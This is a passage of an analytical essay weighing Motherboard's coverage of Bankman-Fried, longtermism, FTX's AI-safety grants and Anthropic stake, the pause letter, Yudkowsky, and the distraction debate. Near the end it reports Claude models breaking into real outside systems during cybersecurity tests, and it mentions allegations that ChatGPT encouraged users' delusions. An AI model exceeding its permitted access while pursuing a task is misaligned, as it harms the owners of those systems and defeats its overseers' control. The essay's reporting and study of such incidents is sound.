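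Ellison had discussed almost exactly this on a blog she later deleted, in a passage that Vice found. She asked whether it is infinitely good to make double-or-nothing bets forever and answered "sort of", because the "upside is unbounded and your downside is bounded at your entire net worth". She joked in parentheses that people who refuse are "lame and not EAs". A joke on a blog is weak evidence of how someone runs a company, but her reasoning contains a serious mistake. Losses stop at a person's net worth only if she is betting her own money. Alameda was betting with loans and customers' deposits, so much of the loss fell on people who had never agreed to the bets, and a careful utilitarian would have counted their losses too.

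### What Ellison told the jury

Ellison, who had pleaded guilty, testified for the prosecution in October 2023. Weiss (2023), in *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, reports her saying that Bankman-Fried believed only maximising utility mattered morally, and that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit into that. Katersky (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*, quotes her as saying that his view made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time".

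She also described his taste for gambling. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he had talked of being willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip if he could win more than that, and that in 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative investments in start-ups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes another flip that would destroy the world on tails and make it twice as good on heads. With a fair coin, that bet only breaks even. Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reports that Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, described the bet more exactly at sentencing, saying Bankman-Fried would risk life on Earth if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater", as with the 51% coin.

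Ellison's account is the best evidence that the ideas served as an excuse, because it concerns private conversations before the collapse. It needs to be discounted somewhat, since she was explaining her own crimes and a former boyfriend's philosophy was convenient to blame. But Bankman-Fried's defence also portrayed him as a man who "makes decisions with math in his head". Judge Kaplan agreed about the maths, and thought it included weighing the chance of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

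Expected value is a method, though, and people can use it to pursue any goal. Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan rejected the defence's picture of Bankman-Fried as an altruist and said he had wanted great political influence. Bankman-Fried had spent over $93 million on political donations and put his own chance of becoming president at 5%.

None of this reported testimony depends on the far future either. A longtermist whose first priority is preventing extinction would have special reason to refuse a bet that risked the planet. Ellison's testimony supports a charge against crude utilitarianism, but Motherboard aimed the accusation in its headline at something narrower.

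How the money was spent gives mixed evidence about motive. At the trial, Peter Easton, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, traced customers' and investors' money into venture investments, political donations, property and loan repayments. White reports in *The FTX trial, day eleven* that customers' money paid for all of a $292 million investment in Modulo Capital and at least $493 million of a $551 million stake in a crypto-mining company. Investments like these are consistent with a plan to build up a fortune before giving it away, but the $16.4 million house bought for Bankman-Fried's parents with investors' money is not.

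### The messages to Kelsey Piper

Days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. He had told her earlier that nobody should do unethical things for a good cause, because of the further harm they cause. She asked whether that had been public relations, and he replied that what he had said was "not true, not really". When she asked if "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, he said yes, a lot of it was, though not all.

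Critics immediately took the messages as proof that effective altruism was a sham. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were divided. Some commenters on the post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* pointed out that Piper had asked about moral limits on the pursuit of good. On that reading, Bankman-Fried had faked his respect for the limits but may have meant what he said about the goal, which supports the claim that the ideas gave him an excuse. If he was disowning the goal too, the ideas gave him neither a motive nor an excuse and served only as cover.

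The first exchange favours the narrow reading, that Bankman-Fried was talking only about rules. But he went on to mock a "dumb game we woke westerners play" of saying the right things to be liked, which seems to cover more than rules.

It is also unclear how candid he was. At the trial his lawyers tried to exclude the messages as hearsay and unfairly prejudicial. The prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, argued that they were likely to be truthful because he thought he was talking privately to someone he trusted, and Kaplan let the jury see them. Piper says she believed he knew they were on the record, and that she emailed him from her work account to say she was writing about the conversation. If she was right, he may have been performing for the public in these messages too.

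Vice took the narrow reading and went further, arguing that Bankman-Fried had lied about ethics to gain wealth and influence for longtermism. His answer doesn't support this theory, because a sincere answer would have fitted it just as well.

Other evidence could have refuted the thesis, such as private plans for FTX that didn't include giving, or sworn testimony from a close colleague that the charity was a joke among friends. Ellison could have given such testimony, but she said nearly the reverse under oath. Vice was therefore probably right that Bankman-Fried had some sincere moral beliefs, though it did not yet have this evidence. The messages it quoted don't mention future generations.

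### Who persuaded whom

Motherboard's two main articles differ on where Bankman-Fried got his longtermism. The profile quotes the *New Yorker*'s report that he held longtermist views "before they held sway over MacAskill". According to the essay, MacAskill "first hooked" him on longtermism at a talk about earning to give.

The essay probably conflated Bankman-Fried's introduction to effective altruism with his introduction to longtermism. MacAskill says he is horrified to have been Bankman-Fried's "entry point" into effective altruism, and a talk on earning to give is about careers and donations. Bankman-Fried could have left the talk planning to get rich for charity, then reached longtermism on his own, before MacAskill, his supposed teacher, did. In that case MacAskill bears less responsibility for Bankman-Fried's longtermism and more for his earning to give, an idea that belongs to effective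 altruism as a whole.

### The courts

A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The defence had asked for six and a half years and the government for 40 to 50. Kaplan also ordered three years of supervised release and the forfeiture of $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying, "He knew it was wrong."

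On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. A federal appeals court rejected this in June 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The ruling means that the jury never had to decide why he did it, so its verdict is consistent with either greed or devotion to a cause.

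*Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 an X account in Bankman-Fried's name praised President Trump's treatment of the crypto industry. Bankman-Fried applied to Trump for a pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, but *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that the kind he sought takes effect only after a sentence has been served. A judge had also refused him a new trial. In September he asked the US Supreme Court for a new trial, according to a CNN report relayed in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

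## AI safety money and the debate on AI risk

Whether longtermist money distorted the debate on AI depends on how much there was and what it funded. In its essay on longtermism, Motherboard reported that the Future Fund could no longer pay about $160 million in commitments, but said almost nothing about the AI projects among them.

### What FTX's money bought

Much of the information was already public. By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, but they made up only $20 million, or 15% of the money. The fund spent more on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and on effective altruism itself ($34 million). One of its largest AI grants, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model.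 Lionel Levine of Cornell's mathematics department got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Most of this money paid for technical research and training, which few newspaper readers would have noticed. A few grants were more closely related to the public debate. The fund offered up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey of AI researchers about when machines would outperform people, and $900,000 for a blogging prize meant to encourage discussion of effective altruism and longtermism. It also gave $500,000 to a project that labels misinformation in popular news articles, a problem that critics of longtermism usually count among present harms.

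The June figures leave out later grants. The most important recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reported that the bankrupt exchange was looking into its payments to the center. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FTX had been bankrupt for six months by then, and its money can hardly explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, though it may have helped build the organisation that collected their signatures.

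FTX's grants were small compared with its investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried led the funding round and that Ellison and Singh took part. Anthropic then had about 40 staff. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts his investment at $500 million, for 13.5% of the company. This investment was 25 times what the Future Fund had spent on AI by June 2022.

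The estate sold the shares in 2024. According to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, 24 buyers took the first batch, and an Abu Dhabi investment company spent $500 million on more than half of it. The estate then sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, as Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale* reported. The total of about $1.34 billion helped to repay FTX's customers. By November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, the same shares were worth some $35 billion. (Grigera Naón credits Jane Street with the whole purchase, but The Block's figures give it $100 million of the first batch.)

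The estate also asked charities to return donations. A court-appointed examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, found that the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. That figure covers FTX donations to all causes. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that it had paid the estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

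In an essay for *Wired* in late November 2022, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued, as Motherboard had not, that effective altruist donors, including Bankman-Fried, were driving AI research in a harmful direction in the name of saving humanity. The Anthropic investment is good evidence for part of her argument. Anthropic announced that the new money would pay for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. FTX's records cannot settle whether this was a good use of safety funding, because people disagree about whether safety research requires the most powerful models or building them is itself the danger.

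The foundation Open Philanthropy was also a larger source of grants than FTX. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, about 17 times the Future Fund's June total. A critic worried about donors' influence on the field should therefore have started with Open Philanthropy, which had no part in the fraud.

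Far larger sums may follow. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The top of the IPO's price range valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, at which 5% of the company would be worth $70 billion. Nobody knows how much of that will go to longtermist causes. Scharpf (2026) also revives an old charge in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, reminding effective altruists that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

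### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters added the names of Xi Jinping and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the institute had to remove them.

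Vice said the institute was host to some of the biggest proponents of longtermism, "a kind of secular religion" that preaches getting very rich in order to solve the problems of the far future. It named Bankman-Fried as a notable recent adherent and noted that Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. The article links Bankman-Fried to the institute only through shared belief and overlooks the more interesting financial link. He had put half a billion dollars into a company that trains large models, and the letter asked such companies to stop.

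The researchers Vice quoted made better objections. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained that the letter cited her paper for a claim the paper did not make. The paper had warned about ever larger language models, but the harms she meant were concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called the letter "misdirection". She wanted openness about training data and laws on where and when companies can use these models. Gebru pointed out that the letter warned about systems beyond GPT-4 but left out GPT-4's own problems, including the low pay of African workers and the trauma the job had caused them.

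Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the letter's questions about machines replacing humanity "nonsense". But in a tweet Vice also quoted, he granted that these were "valid long-term concerns" and objected that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. One of his worries was practical and did not depend on views about future generations. He feared that exaggerating the models' powers would lead companies to lock them down, making it harder for outsiders to find and fix security flaws.

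Bengio, who had signed, told reporters that governments needed the six months to understand, audit and verify the systems. He also warned of a dangerous concentration of power and a threat to democracy. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president, feared that people would lose control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Vice found "hints of fear-mongering" in this and complained that neither man had offered a concrete measure beyond the pause. But the two sides had more in common than the article allowed. Concentrated power was the first harm on Bender's list, and the letter, as Vice itself quoted it, asked for safety protocols that independent experts would audit.

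A person with no interest in the far future could have signed the letter, so calling it longtermist does not answer it. About eight billion people are alive now, and a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to an average of 80 million deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Someone could also have signed because companies were releasing products faster than anyone could test them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent sceptic about large language models, signed because he thought the letter imperfect but right in spirit. To rebut the letter, a critic has to show that the risk is much smaller than 1%, or that a pause would not reduce it.

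The signatories' backers and beliefs do matter in one respect. Most readers cannot check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe and have to trust whoever offers it, so it is reasonable to ask who funds that person and what else they believe. Vice could have used the longtermist connection as a reason to look for independent opinions, such as Bengio's, which favoured the pause.

### Yudkowsky and nuclear war

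Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over 20 years, thought the letter asked for too little. In *TIME* he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Vice ran Matthew Gault's article about the piece under the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI" and opened it by saying that Yudkowsky wanted countries to use "the threat of nuclear war" to stop the technology.

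Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to limit computing power, enforced if necessary by destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange.

The headline is harsh, but it has some basis. Yudkowsky believed that continuing would kill everyone, and anyone who believes that must think a nuclear war that left survivors would be less bad. Vice's summary is further from the text. Accepting some risk that an airstrike leads to nuclear war is different from threatening to start one, much as a government that sends ships through a contested strait accepts a risk of war without threatening it. Later the article states that Yudkowsky would have the world "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop".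 The passages it quotes contain no such threat. To Gault's credit, he quoted the most important sentences in full, so readers who got past the opening could judge for themselves. (His last paragraph does garble one of them, putting into quotation marks a phrase about national interests that Yudkowsky did not write.)

Gault's main objection is that war would follow if China or the United States bombed a data centre in the other's heartland. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the targets would be in countries outside the agreement, so this could happen only if one of the two had refused to join. That was quite likely in 2023, and Yudkowsky did not explain how to persuade them. He is also willing to risk so much only because he is nearly certain that advanced AI will be fatal. Someone who shares all his values but puts the danger at 1% could still think the plan reckless.

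Gault did not argue about that probability at length. He called the idea "a fantasy problem" and retold an old story about Yudkowsky banning discussion of a thought experiment on his forum.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Luccioni's and Narayanan's complaint soon had wide support. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The essay *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. The complaint is partly a factual claim, which may be true of some groups but not others among the public, donors and governments.

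There is now good experimental evidence on how the public responds to warnings about existential risk from AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

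Headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, which also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the effect was weaker in the third. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

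In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It was probably a fluke, because the same comparison in the third and largest experiment showed a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance.

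Writers worried about extinction quickly took the findings as vindication. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured what people said just after reading a handful of headlines. They cannot show the effects of months of such coverage, and the participants were not deciding which bills to draft or which charities to fund. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the effects on funding and regulators' attention.

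There is less evidence about funding for work on AI's present harms, but it doesn't suggest a collapse. In August 2023, after the spring's alarm about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Still, these groups might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and foundations often take a long time to change their priorities. Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates also mostly held steady or rose, although ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything connected with AI.

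Government action on AI only partly supports the critics' account. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies do their part, but critics had reason to doubt that they would.

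Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so increases present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques this argument premise by premise and suggests a simpler explanation for the boom, in which ChatGPT excited investors and the rush to build more systems then made people worry about extinction. The timing seems to fit, since the loudest warnings came months after ChatGPT's release, but that doesn't rule out talk of extinction also attracting some investment.

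Müller and Spielkamp make the most careful case for the critical view. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present dangers and work on future ones could, in principle, help each other. Their main objection, discussed earlier with the 100-to-1 test, is that longtermism lets countless future lives, even at a tiny probability, outweigh any violation of rights today. They add that such calculations give more weight to disasters with a short, easily modelled chain of causes. A longer chain, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat, gets less attention although it may be just as plausible.

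This is a good case against strong longtermism, but it has less support as an account of what has happened to attention and money. Müller and Spielkamp cite Open Philanthropy's spending and a policy fellow it placed with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that longtermist funders had access to power, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms because of it. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermists "conveniently" focus on risks that do not threaten companies' business models. The pause letter does not fit this argument well, since it called for the companies to stop training their most valuable products.

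### The parrots

Motherboard was confident that extinction was a fantasy because of how it understood AI. In the Yudkowsky article, Vice called even the most advanced systems "stochastic parrots" with no independent mind. The phrase, from the title of the paper by Bender, Gebru and others, suggests a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. A few lines later, Gault wrote that a model with enough plugins might already be able to take a task from a scammer and carry it out, manipulating people along the way. That was a shrewd guess about where the technology was going, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems were stochastic parrots.

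In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide it, so the incidents bear little resemblance to Yudkowsky's hostile alien mind. They also don't settle whether the models understand anything. But the word "parrot" was reassuring in practice because it implied that such a system could only talk, and the incidents remove that reassurance. A reader who relied on Motherboard in 2023 would have been badly prepared for software that breaks into other people's computers while pursuing a task.

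The critics' other main point has held up much better. Luccioni and Gebru wanted regulators to look at injuries to living people from products already on sale. In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harms of this kind, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions and failed to discourage suicide. The courts have yet to test the claims.
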